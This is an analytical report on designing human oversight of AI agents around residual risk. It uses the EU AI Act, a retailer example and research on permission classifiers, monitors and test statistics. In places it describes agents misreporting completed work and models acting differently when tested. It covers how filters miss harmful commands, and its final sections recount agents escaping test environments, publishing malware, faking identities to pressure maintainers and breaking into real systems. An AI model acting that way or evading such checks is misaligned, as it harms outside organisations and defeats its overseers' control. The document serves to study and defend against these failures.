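# Residual risk as the design target for human oversight of AI systems

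## Residual risk and the job it leaves to a human overseer

Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have applied safeguards to a system. The term comes from product safety, where engineers accept that no set of precautions eliminates the chance of harm and that somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. For AI systems, managing that risk is often one person's job. A company tests a model before release and adds automated checks, then assigns an employee to approve its actions, watch it run or review its work the next day. Regulators call this human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for AI systems in sensitive uses.

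Earlier checks remove the mistakes that are easy to detect, so the human overseer sees an unrepresentative sample of the system's mistakes. A mistake that got past every check may well look normal to a person too. Whoever designs the oversight therefore needs to know which mistakes are left before deciding who should review what, and when.

### Hazard, risk and safeguard

An online retailer might use a coding agent to maintain its shops. This is an AI system that writes and runs software commands on its own to reach a goal that an engineer sets. For this work, the agent has a password to the production database, which holds the live prices, orders and customer addresses.

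A hazard is a potential source of harm. Here it is the agent's power to change or delete live records, which exists even when nothing goes wrong. Risk also includes the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard for companies that provide AI systems. For example, the agent may quite often misspell a product name, a minor harm, and very rarely overwrite every customer's address, a severe one.

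A safeguard is any measure that prevents a failure, stops it or limits its harm. The retailer has several. It tests the agent on a copy of the database. A filter, an automated check that can block an action before it takes effect, refuses any command that would delete a whole table. A monitor watches the running system and raises an alert, often after the action, when the number of records suddenly falls. Backups limit the damage. The retailer also assigns a person, the overseer, to review, interrupt or reverse what the agent does.

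Suppose an engineer asks the agent to convert the Swiss shop's prices from francs to euros. The agent converts the entire price column, including the German shop's prices, which were already in euros. The tests did not reveal this failure because the test copy held only Swiss products. The filter allows the command because it deletes nothing, and the monitor raises no alert because the number of records stays the same. This failure is therefore part of the residual risk after testing, filtering and monitoring. It also remains after human review unless the overseer catches the error in a valid command that changes the column the task was about.

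### The order of safety measures

The AI Act ranks safety measures in the same order as product-safety engineers do. The order is in paragraph 5 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds mitigation and control measures for the risks that design cannot eliminate. Finally, it gives the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, information and, where appropriate, training.

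For the retailer, design means giving the agent a copy of the data or a read-only password. Either removes the hazard without anyone having to notice anything. If the agent's job requires changes to live records, the retailer falls back on the filter, the monitor and the backups. Teaching engineers about the agent's known weaknesses, such as its handling of tables that several countries share, comes after those. This order puts the more reliable measures first. A missing permission stops every command that needs it, including those nobody foresaw, while a warning in a manual works only if someone recalls it at the right moment.

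A human check spans two steps of this ladder. An approval button is a control measure, which belongs to the second step, but the engineer who presses it relies on information and training, which belong to the third. The check therefore has the weakness of the last step even where it is documented under the second. If the retailer adds approval without first cutting the agent's permissions, its engineer will spend time on commands that the agent never needed the power to issue.

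### Where the AI Act places the person

Articles 9 and 14 of the Act bind only the providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure, exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. An agent that maintains a retailer's price tables normally falls outside that list, though it would be covered if it served, say, as a safety component in a power grid. The retailer can use the two articles as a template for good design but has no legal duty to follow them.

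Neither article applies yet, even to high-risk systems. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new start dates for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products under Annex I. The annotated text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same dates for the human oversight article. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, and by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had been published.

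Under Article 9(5), the provider must take measures such that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The second condition matters because the risks from twenty hazards can each be acceptable but add up to an unacceptable total. Neither the article nor the draft standard from CEN-CENELEC sets an acceptable level. The draft standard would require providers to set objective criteria and evaluate the residual risk against them. In practice, the company that sells the system therefore decides how much residual risk is acceptable, and that decision belongs with the safety case.

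Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements" in the same section of the Act (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). Those other requirements cover risk management under Article 9, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, accuracy and cybersecurity. The words "in particular" keep the overseer's remit broad while emphasising the risks that remain after those requirements are applied.

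Paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, to monitor it for anomalies, to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite other evidence. The paragraph requires these abilities, but it doesn't require overseers to catch a given share of failures, and being aware of a bias is weaker than resisting it. A provider could turn each requirement into a checklist item. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers such checklists and concludes that they may fall short of the Act's broader goal of mitigating the risks. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026)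 describe the worst outcome as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

### Before or after the human check

Articles 9 and 14 of the Act are circular. Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable, and Article 14 assigns a person to deal with risks that remain after the provider has complied with Article 9. The Act does not settle whether the provider should count the human check when judging the residual risk.

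The wording of Article 14(2) favours leaving the human overseer out when judging whether residual risk is acceptable, because oversight addresses the risks that remain after the other requirements are met. Gaube and colleagues likewise describe the article as a means of mitigating the residual risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. The Commission has taken a comparable line on which systems count as high-risk. Human involvement "has no effect" on that classification, according to its guidelines as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), so a company cannot escape the high-risk rules by adding an approver. This supports the reading only by analogy, because classification and acceptability are separate tests. If the human is left out, the retailer has to find its agent's risk tolerable without anyone monitoring it, and the engineer provides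 an extra margin of safety. This standard is demanding, and it makes Article 14 look slightly odd, since a provider that had reached an acceptable level of risk by technical means would have little left for an overseer to do.

Article 9 itself, however, suggests that human oversight should count when residual risk is assessed. Its fourth paragraph requires providers to consider how all the requirements of the section work in combination, and human oversight is one of them. A human check also fits naturally under the "control measures" of paragraph 5, and Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on sale, early enough to include them in the assessment. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, seems to take a similar view. Its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) lets oversight and other safeguards partly replace each other, so the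 less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other verification has to be.

When a provider counts human oversight toward reducing risk, its risk estimate depends on how well the overseer performs. Suppose the provider assumes that the engineer stops nine in ten of the harmful commands that reach the screen, but the engineer actually stops only three in ten. Seven in ten then get through instead of one, and the risk is seven times the level the provider judged acceptable.

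The second reading fits Article 9 better, while the first better describes the task that Article 14(2) gives to the person. Both can be right because they concern different quantities. The residual risk before the human check is the overseer's workload, which a designer needs to know to specify the job. The residual risk after the check is what the provider has to accept. If a document uses one phrase for both, a provider can cite the overseer as the reason the remaining risk is acceptable, and cite the low remaining risk as the reason for not testing the overseer. Writers can avoid this by naming the safeguards each time, as in "residual risk after testing and filtering" or "residual risk after the engineer's review".

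Some risks may be left to the overseer without the provider having judged whether they are acceptable. Article 9(3) limits the provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, but Article 14(2) contains no such limit. A retailer's undocumented habit of keeping two currencies in one column could be one of these risks, since arguably no provider could have designed it out.

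The standards committee may be moving to limit how much residual risk a provider can leave to its customers' staff. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has a clause called "Limitations on residual risk" in its part on measures that deployers carry out. The clause's heading suggests such a limit, but the draft is not yet settled. DIN's public enquiry on it ran until 7 October 2026.

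### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

"Human oversight" can mean several jobs, which differ mainly in when the human acts. The retailer could make the agent pause before every command until an engineer approves or refuses it, which specialists call having a human in the loop. It could let the agent run while an engineer follows the log and stops the agent if something looks wrong, which puts the human on the loop. Or an engineer could review the changes the next morning and restore anything that needs it, which puts the human after the loop.

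Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control means operational measures that prevent failures by acting before or during the system's operation. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid the next one. By these definitions, approving each command is control and reviewing yesterday's changes is oversight. Watching the log can involve both, because noticing a problem is oversight and halting the agent is control. Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight can prevent a failure only if it can trigger some control. An engineer watching the log therefore needs a working stop command to prevent a failure.

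The Act's term is wider than theirs, since its list of abilities includes overriding an output and stopping the system. "Overseer" has the same wide sense here and covers all three jobs. A last-line human is an overseer with no further safeguard after them to prevent a failure from causing harm. The engineer who approves commands is not a last-line human if a colleague checks the prices before the shop displays them, but becomes one if the retailer drops that check.

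Timing also determines whether a person can reduce the likelihood of harm or only its severity. Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers these two components of risk. In the currency example, an approver could lower the likelihood by refusing the command. Someone watching the log could lower the severity by having the wrong prices taken down after ten minutes instead of a day. The reviewer next morning can restore the price column but cannot recall the parcels that went out overnight. The choice of role therefore depends on the time to harm, the interval between the first visible sign of a failure and the point after which nobody can prevent its harm. Where harm is easy to reverse, late review may be enough. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which catch some frauds only after the payment but still in time to reverse it.

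Approval can be empty oversight, even though it comes earliest and so looks safest. Manheim and Homewood argue that an engineer who only confirms a decision the process has already made adds just a veneer of oversight to an automated system. They also regard real-time human oversight as not meaningful when a language model changes the code of a complex system, because even the system's developers often do not understand what a change will do. Unit tests or formal proofs can do better. Their argument is strong for a change that affects many parts of a large program, but weaker for a single database command, because the retailer can compute the command's effect in advance and show the engineer a list of old and new prices. Whether approval is meaningful therefore depends on what the person gets to see and on how well people stay attentive over a long series of approvals.

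Unlike approval, later review can remove the cause of an error. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at many outputs together and then change the system. For example, an engineer who finds three currency errors in a month of logs can have the column split in two. This is a design measure, the first step on the ladder, and it means later overseers no longer have to catch that error.

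### Designing for the failures that remain

The system's average error is a misleading starting point for human oversight. Knowing that the agent gets two commands in a hundred wrong may suggest that someone should look at its commands, but it doesn't show which errors the safeguards would miss. In an invented example, the retailer collects 200 harmful commands, 190 of which its automated safeguards would stop. It then shows all 200 to an engineer, who spots 160. The engineer's catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a safeguard stops, is 80 percent. If that rate also held for the ten commands the automated safeguards would miss, two would get through.

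The result does not support such an estimate. The engineer's 160 catches could include all ten of the commands that the machines missed, or none of them, because all 160 could be among the other 190. The relevant figure is the conditional catch rate, the catch rate on failures that earlier safeguards missed, and here it could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent. If the machines and the engineer find the same commands hard, it will be near the bottom of that range. An average also gives every error the same weight, so a misspelled product name counts as much as a wrong price on every item in the catalogue.

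Designing oversight around the residual risk changes the overseer's job. To catch the currency failure, the overseer needs to see the currency of each affected row and the prices before and after, which the text of the command does not show. The right person may be someone from the pricing team who knows what a coffee machine costs in Germany, and they need to review only the commands that change prices. If a failure gives no visible sign before the harm is done, it may be that no overseer can help and that the money should go into a tighter permission or a delay before changes take effect.

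Manheim and Homewood build this into their proposal for documentation. They use "supervision" to mean control and oversight together, and they hold that it exists to address a specific risk or group of risks, which the documentation must name. The documentation must also state what the human does, under what conditions the method works, how it can fail and when somebody will review it. For each pairing of a risk with a method, it should record how quickly the failure happens, how severe it is and how easily it can be detected. "An engineer approves all commands" would not meet these requirements, because it doesn't name a failure the engineer should catch.

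Such a list covers only the failures somebody has thought of, but part of the case for having a person there is that people sometimes notice what nobody predicted. The reference to "unexpected performance" in Article 14(4) relies on this. Manheim and Homewood grant that the most advanced AI systems may pose risks that no one can identify beforehand, but they see this as a reason to doubt oversight and control in general, since both depend on knowing what to look for. A retailer can reasonably have someone watch for surprises, but it has no basis for estimating what share of them that person would catch, so it should not subtract anything from the residual risk on that account.

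## Listing the failures that testing, filtering and monitoring leave

A designer can find out which failures reach the overseer by examining what the tests, the filter and the monitor each let through. Statistics can put an upper limit on what the tests missed, and researchers have measured how often working filters let harmful commands pass. For the monitor, the designer mostly has to check what it records and how quickly somebody responds.

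### What testing leaves

A test can reveal only the failures in the cases somebody chose to run. No number of runs on the retailer's Swiss-only test copy would have exposed the conversion of German prices. Agents leave more cases untested because they choose their own steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. They also conclude that most companies deploying agents cannot afford reliable coverage, because testing behaviour over many steps costs far more than testing single answers.

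Even on the cases that the tests do cover, a clean record leaves room for rare failures. Suppose that each run fails with probability p and that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect another. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

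(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent runs without a failure, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. If the retailer's agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the absence of a side effect from a trial does not show that the drug never causes it.

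Whether 1 in 1,000 is low depends on the volume of work. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. At 400 tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one failure every two and a half days on average. The retailer would need 300,000 runs without a failure to lower the limit to 1 in 100,000.

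With a smaller budget, a clean result provides almost no evidence about very rare failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, 3,000 runs would produce no failures 97 percent of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that for any cap on the number of test runs, there is a harm rate below which a harm-free result is not informative evidence of safety.

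The n in the rule is the number of independent runs, but published test counts often measure something else. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports on prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models. Dividing 3 by 720 gives a limit of 0.4 percent. However, the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeats of a scenario always ended the same way, the sample would contain only 72 independent observations, and the limit would be about 4 percent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in several developers' reports. One result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and another counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each.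 A reported 0 percent without a denominator is even weaker evidence, since it may be a small number rounded down.

The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. Once the retailer opens a Danish shop, changes the layout of its price table or installs a new version of the model, the 3,000 clean runs no longer support a limit of 1 in 1,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test, including that results carry over from one setting to another. The certified figure can change a great deal when those assumptions change.

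The evidence is weaker still if a model recognises tests, because it may behave differently outside them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that switches to a single strategy whenever it infers that it is under test. Every result then reflects that strategy, which caps what any combination of tests can reveal. The retailer could still calculate a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it would apply only to failures during tests.

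When tests produce failures, the retailer can fix the kinds it has seen but not the others. The Good–Turing estimator, a classic method, estimates the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. With 60 such kinds in 3,000 runs, the chance is about 2 percent. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit on this chance that a tester can check after every run, stopping as soon as it is low enough. They tried it on 5,001 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents. At most 1,033 of these contained failures, which fell into 538 categories, or fewer than two failed sessions per category on average.

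With so much variety, the procedure needed an average of 3,045 labelled sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. The guarantee requires independent sampling, and if the test tasks differ from the real ones, the tester must know by how much. Under those conditions, the retailer can add an entry for the failures missing from its list, covering how often they would occur but not how much harm they would do.

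### What filters leave

A filter misses harmful actions that resemble permitted ones. Several coding agents now use a permission classifier instead of a fixed rule like the retailer's. The classifier is a language model that judges whether the user authorised each proposed action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but it also let through more actions that should have been blocked. On 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted,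 the first stage alone missed 6.6 percent and the two stages together missed 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the true rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a command that overwrites the project's history. The retailer's filter would face the same problem with a request to tidy up the Swiss prices, which might or might not cover a table that other shops use.

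Ambiguous requests raise the miss rate sharply. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale files, where the permitted targets were close to forbidden ones. The classifier missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe actions it received. The share of all unsafe actions that went through was higher, at 81.0 percent, because 36.8 percent of the actions that changed anything were file edits, which Claude Code allowed without consulting the classifier. The agent edited files when it could not find the usual command, not to evade the check. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures do not contradict the 17 percent, which comes from mistakes in ordinary work, while their test deliberately targets the boundary of what the user allowed.

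Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same requests on three newer products. The products' permission checkers approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope in Claude Code (54 percent), 78 of 84 in OpenAI's Codex (93 percent) and 28 of 35 in Alibaba's Qwen Code (80 percent). In 132 of the 143 cases, the checker had not been told the rule that the action broke, for example that users may delete only their own files. The rule appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands.

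Once the researchers added the rules to the requests, the checkers missed 8 to 26 percent of the same actions. The agents also improved, and none proposed an action outside the permitted scope in 384 complete reruns with the rules stated. The retailer should therefore write down which tables each task may change before it assigns such failures to an overseer. Its results may be worse than these, because Yang and colleagues took their rules from the benchmark's answer key, and a company has no answer key for its own work. Some failures remain even when the rules are stated. Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always with a rationale that mentioned reversibility or limited scale.

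Some harmful commands are impossible to recognise from their text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command refers to. In another case, a user asked the agent to run a project's database migration command. Claude Code's classifier allowed it, but the command also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running each command in an isolated copy and deciding whether to allow it based on the observed effects. This method was tested inside Claude Code on 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden in a tool. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of tasks with the built-in classifier and 6.9 percent with the proposed method, which blocked 2.0 percent of the harmless counterparts. For the retailer, such a filter could compare the price column before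 and after a command, but it could not safely try out a payment or an email, because effects outside the copy cannot be undone.

Developers can also improve a filter by attacking it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the British AI safety company tested Anthropic's classifier, partly by inserting failures of different severity into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the attacks covered general failures, data theft and other safety threats. Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo Research then tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic never received. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7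 percent.

The 7 percent is a miss rate for synthetic attacks designed to find weaknesses. Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted and warns against reading the figure as a miss rate on real traffic. Honest mistakes can be harder to catch than attacks because they can look more like authorised work, so the figure should not be treated as a worst case either. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17 percent of the real overeager actions but only 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. The 7 percent figure also includes attacks that Anthropic had already used to strengthen the classifier, so the rate for entirely new ones may be higher. To estimate how much its own filter misses, the retailer would have to test it on harmful commands from its own kind of work.

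### What monitors leave

A monitor cannot raise an alert about something its log doesn't contain. The retailer's monitor only counts records, so it cannot detect a wrong price. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of one such gap on their permission checkers. A command to cancel a computing job contains only the job's identifier, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier query. Checkers given the rules but not the query results missed 60 percent of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4 percent when they had both. A monitor working from the same incomplete log would miss the same kind of violation.

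According to Apollo Research, logging everything raises costs, slows decisions and increases the risk of prompt injection, since text that an attacker has planted in a file can end up in the monitor's input. Anthropic doesn't show its classifier the results of commands, mainly because of the injection risk.

A complete log can also mislead if it relies on the agent's own account. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes misstate what a tool returned or write reports that conceal failures. In an experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Codex reported a task as complete in 11 of 36 steps although its work passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. A monitor that relied on Codex's reports would have counted those 11 as successes. The retailer's monitor should therefore read prices directly from the database.

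A correct alert prevents harm only if the delay before the alert plus the time someone needs to respond is shorter than the time to harm. Suppose the monitor checks the database every five minutes and the engineer on duty needs ten minutes to read an alert and stop the agent. The engineer might be able to remove a wrong price before many customers have ordered, but could not stop an email that goes out to 40,000 customers in two minutes.

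Wu and colleagues tested a system that lets each command run and then shows the agent a summary of the changes so that the agent can undo them. Of 682 tasks with varied risks, 21.2 percent ended in harm, compared with 19.7 percent when nothing checked the agent. The system did not reduce harm on these tasks, though the difference is too small to show that it increased harm. Wu and colleagues explain that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

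Intervening earlier also has a drawback. Apollo Research describes the choice between stopping an agent when it introduces a risky change and stopping it when it runs or publishes that change. Stopping it early interrupts work that might never have caused harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to intervene.

### Failures between the safeguards

Going through the safeguards one at a time misses failures that arise from the way they work together. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use in aviation, rail and the car industry, looks for these. It treats an accident as a loss of control over a process, so it can find dangerous situations in which every component works as designed. The analysis has four stages:

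1. Name the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. For the retailer, one loss is that customers pay wrong prices, and the dangerous state is a shop that displays prices nobody has verified.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give instructions to each part of the system and what information comes back. Here it includes the engineer, the agent, the filter, the monitor, the database and the backups.
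3. Take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe: because nobody performs it, because performing it causes harm, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

One of the retailer's control actions is restoring the price table from a backup. This might not happen at all if the monitor sends its alerts to an engineer who is on holiday. The engineer might also restore the table after the parcels have left, or stop halfway and leave half the table in francs. Restoring the table could itself cause harm if the backup contains the wrong prices and overwrites corrections that staff have made since. This could happen if the nightly backup ran ten minutes after the agent's mistake and replaced the last good copy. A list of model errors would include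 the faulty conversion and the backup as its remedy, but not the problem with the backup's timing that can make the remedy useless.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its research. Mylius found that the software might request a human audit only after suspicious code had run. A command to reset the agent's memory might fail without anyone noticing, because nothing checks that it worked. The agent might persuade the auditor to approve a harmful solution, and managers under competitive pressure might delay a shutdown after an attempted theft of data. Of these four failures, only the persuasion would probably appear on a list of things the model might get wrong.

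The demonstration was on paper, and Mylius does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed these scenarios. STPA gives no probabilities, so it can add failures to the list but not show which matter most. A pilot at Google, which Mylius cites, provides some evidence of practical value. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in existing services, and correcting them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

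### The remaining failure classes

The retailer can now sort the remaining failures into classes. Some follow directly from the gaps above, such as plausible errors that no test covered and irreversible actions that finish before anyone is alerted. Others need more explanation.

Harm can build up over many small steps that are each acceptable alone. If the agent lowers the price of a slow-selling lamp by 2 percent every night, the price halves in about five weeks, although no single command looks unusual. Wu and colleagues say that splitting harm across harmless-looking commands might get around their method, but they did not test this.

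Many copies of an agent can also make the same error. If the retailer runs one copy for each of its 30 national shops, all of them use the same model and similar instructions, so they are likely to misread a new tax rule in the same way. An error that would affect one shop a month if the copies failed independently can then affect all 30 on one night.

An agent's output can persuade whoever reviews it. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot argue for its actions. When the company included both those explanations and the results of commands, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. An engineer who approves a change based on the agent's summary lacks this protection.

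A safeguard may also be off when a failure occurs. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Suppose a filter catches 93 percent of harmful commands when it is on, but is off in a quarter of sessions. If harmful commands are equally common in all sessions, the filter catches about 70 percent of them overall.

Finally, some choices depend on a value judgement that nobody has made in advance. If a warehouse has 50 heaters and 80 paid orders, for example, the agent cannot look up in the database who should go without. The unstated rules in the study by Yang and colleagues are different, because somebody could have written them into the request.

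The table gives an invented example of each class at the retailer. A failure can belong to several classes, for example when 30 copies all send the same irreversible email.

| Failure class | Example | Why testing, filtering and monitoring miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong output | The agent converts German prices that were already in euros. | **Tests:** the copy held only Swiss products. **Filter:** the agent may change prices. **Monitor:** the number of records stays the same. |
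| Fast irreversible action | The agent emails every customer a discount code meant for one. | **Tests:** the copy has only one customer on its mailing list. **Filter:** the agent may send emails. **Monitor:** the alert comes after the emails have gone. |
| Harm spread over many small steps | The agent cuts a lamp's price by 2 percent every night. | **Tests:** each run covers a single night. **Filter:** it checks one command at a time. **Monitor:** each daily change is below the alert threshold. |
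| Same error across many copies | Agents in 30 shops apply the same wrong tax rate. | **Tests:** they predate the new tax rule. **Filter:** it allows the same valid command in every shop. **Monitor:** it compares the shops with each other, so none stands out. |
| Output that persuades its reviewer | The agent describes the loss of customer notes as "removing duplicates". | **Tests:** they contained no notes that looked alike. **Filter:** it accepts the agent's explanation. **Monitor:** it logs the task under the agent's description. |
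| Safeguard misconfigured or off | An engineer disables the filter for an urgent repair and forgets to restore it. | **Tests:** they ran with the filter on. **Filter:** it does not run. **Monitor:** it shows no blocked commands, as on any quiet day. |
| Choice that needs a value judgement | The agent cancels the newest customers' heater orders during a shortage. | **Tests:** nobody defined a right answer. **Filter:** the agent may cancel orders. **Monitor:** the number of cancellations matches the shortage. |

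## Checking the list against real incidents

Real incidents show which failures got past safeguards and whether anyone could have responded. A designer can compare incidents by asking the same questions about each: what failed, which safeguards the failure got past, who or what noticed it, how long that took, and whether the assigned overseer could have acted.

Most of the well-documented cases from 2026 come from tests run by developers and evaluators. In many of these tests, agents try to break into practice networks, and the testers switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. Such cases cannot show how much a complete set of safeguards would miss, but they do show how long a failure can run before a person learns of it and what that person needs to stop it.

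### An outside maintainer rejects malicious code

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. Each run placed an agent in a simulated network and gave it a task, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise used seven models and two versions of the network. AISI gave the agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it, and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

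In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are far from independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt contributed by leading the agent to believe the exercise had no solution within its intended scope. However, agents also went beyond that scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

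The Mythos 5 agent apparently mistook a public open-source project for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then used invented identities to press the project's maintainers to approve it. According to the extracts Willison (2026) published from AISI's technical report, an outside user grew suspicious, tried the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. A maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although the agent briefly had access to the outside user's isolated environment.

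The activity began on 25 July. AISI's own staff learned of it through a different sign on the morning of 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team started reading the agent's records within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The outside user's warning must have come before the shutdown, because the agent replied to it.

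AISI's staff therefore had the authority to stop the agent, logs of its actions and a working shutdown procedure, but for about three days they had no signal that they needed to use them. AISI attributes this partly to its monitoring, which detected unusual traffic after the event and was not built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The maintainer knew much less about the agent but was better placed to stop it. An open-source project normally sends each outside change to a maintainer, and the change has no effect until the maintainer accepts it. The failure therefore came to the maintainer for review, with no deadline, and doing nothing was safe. The maintainer also had only one proposal to judge and could compare it with the rest of the project's code, while AISI had the records of 122 long runs.

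The two also differed in what looked normal to them. In a hacking exercise, even a well-behaved agent produces a log full of attacks, so an attack on a real project can resemble the assigned task. A maintainer who receives a bug fix expects no attack. The maintainer also had a warning from someone who had run the code, which is better evidence than an endorsement from an unknown account.

The maintainer was the last-line human for this route to harm, although AISI had not assigned the role and could not have relied on it. The institute acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One catch is also weak evidence about maintainers in general, since it could have happened even if they caught only 5 percent of such attempts.

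### Failures that nobody was watching for

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own past cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents, and by the next day it had identified three. In each, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left internet access open.

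Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. In the most damaging case, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In another case, an outside safeguard did respond. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose passwords and keys Claude obtained and used. The removal was fast compared with the response in the other 2026 incidents, but harm had already occurred.

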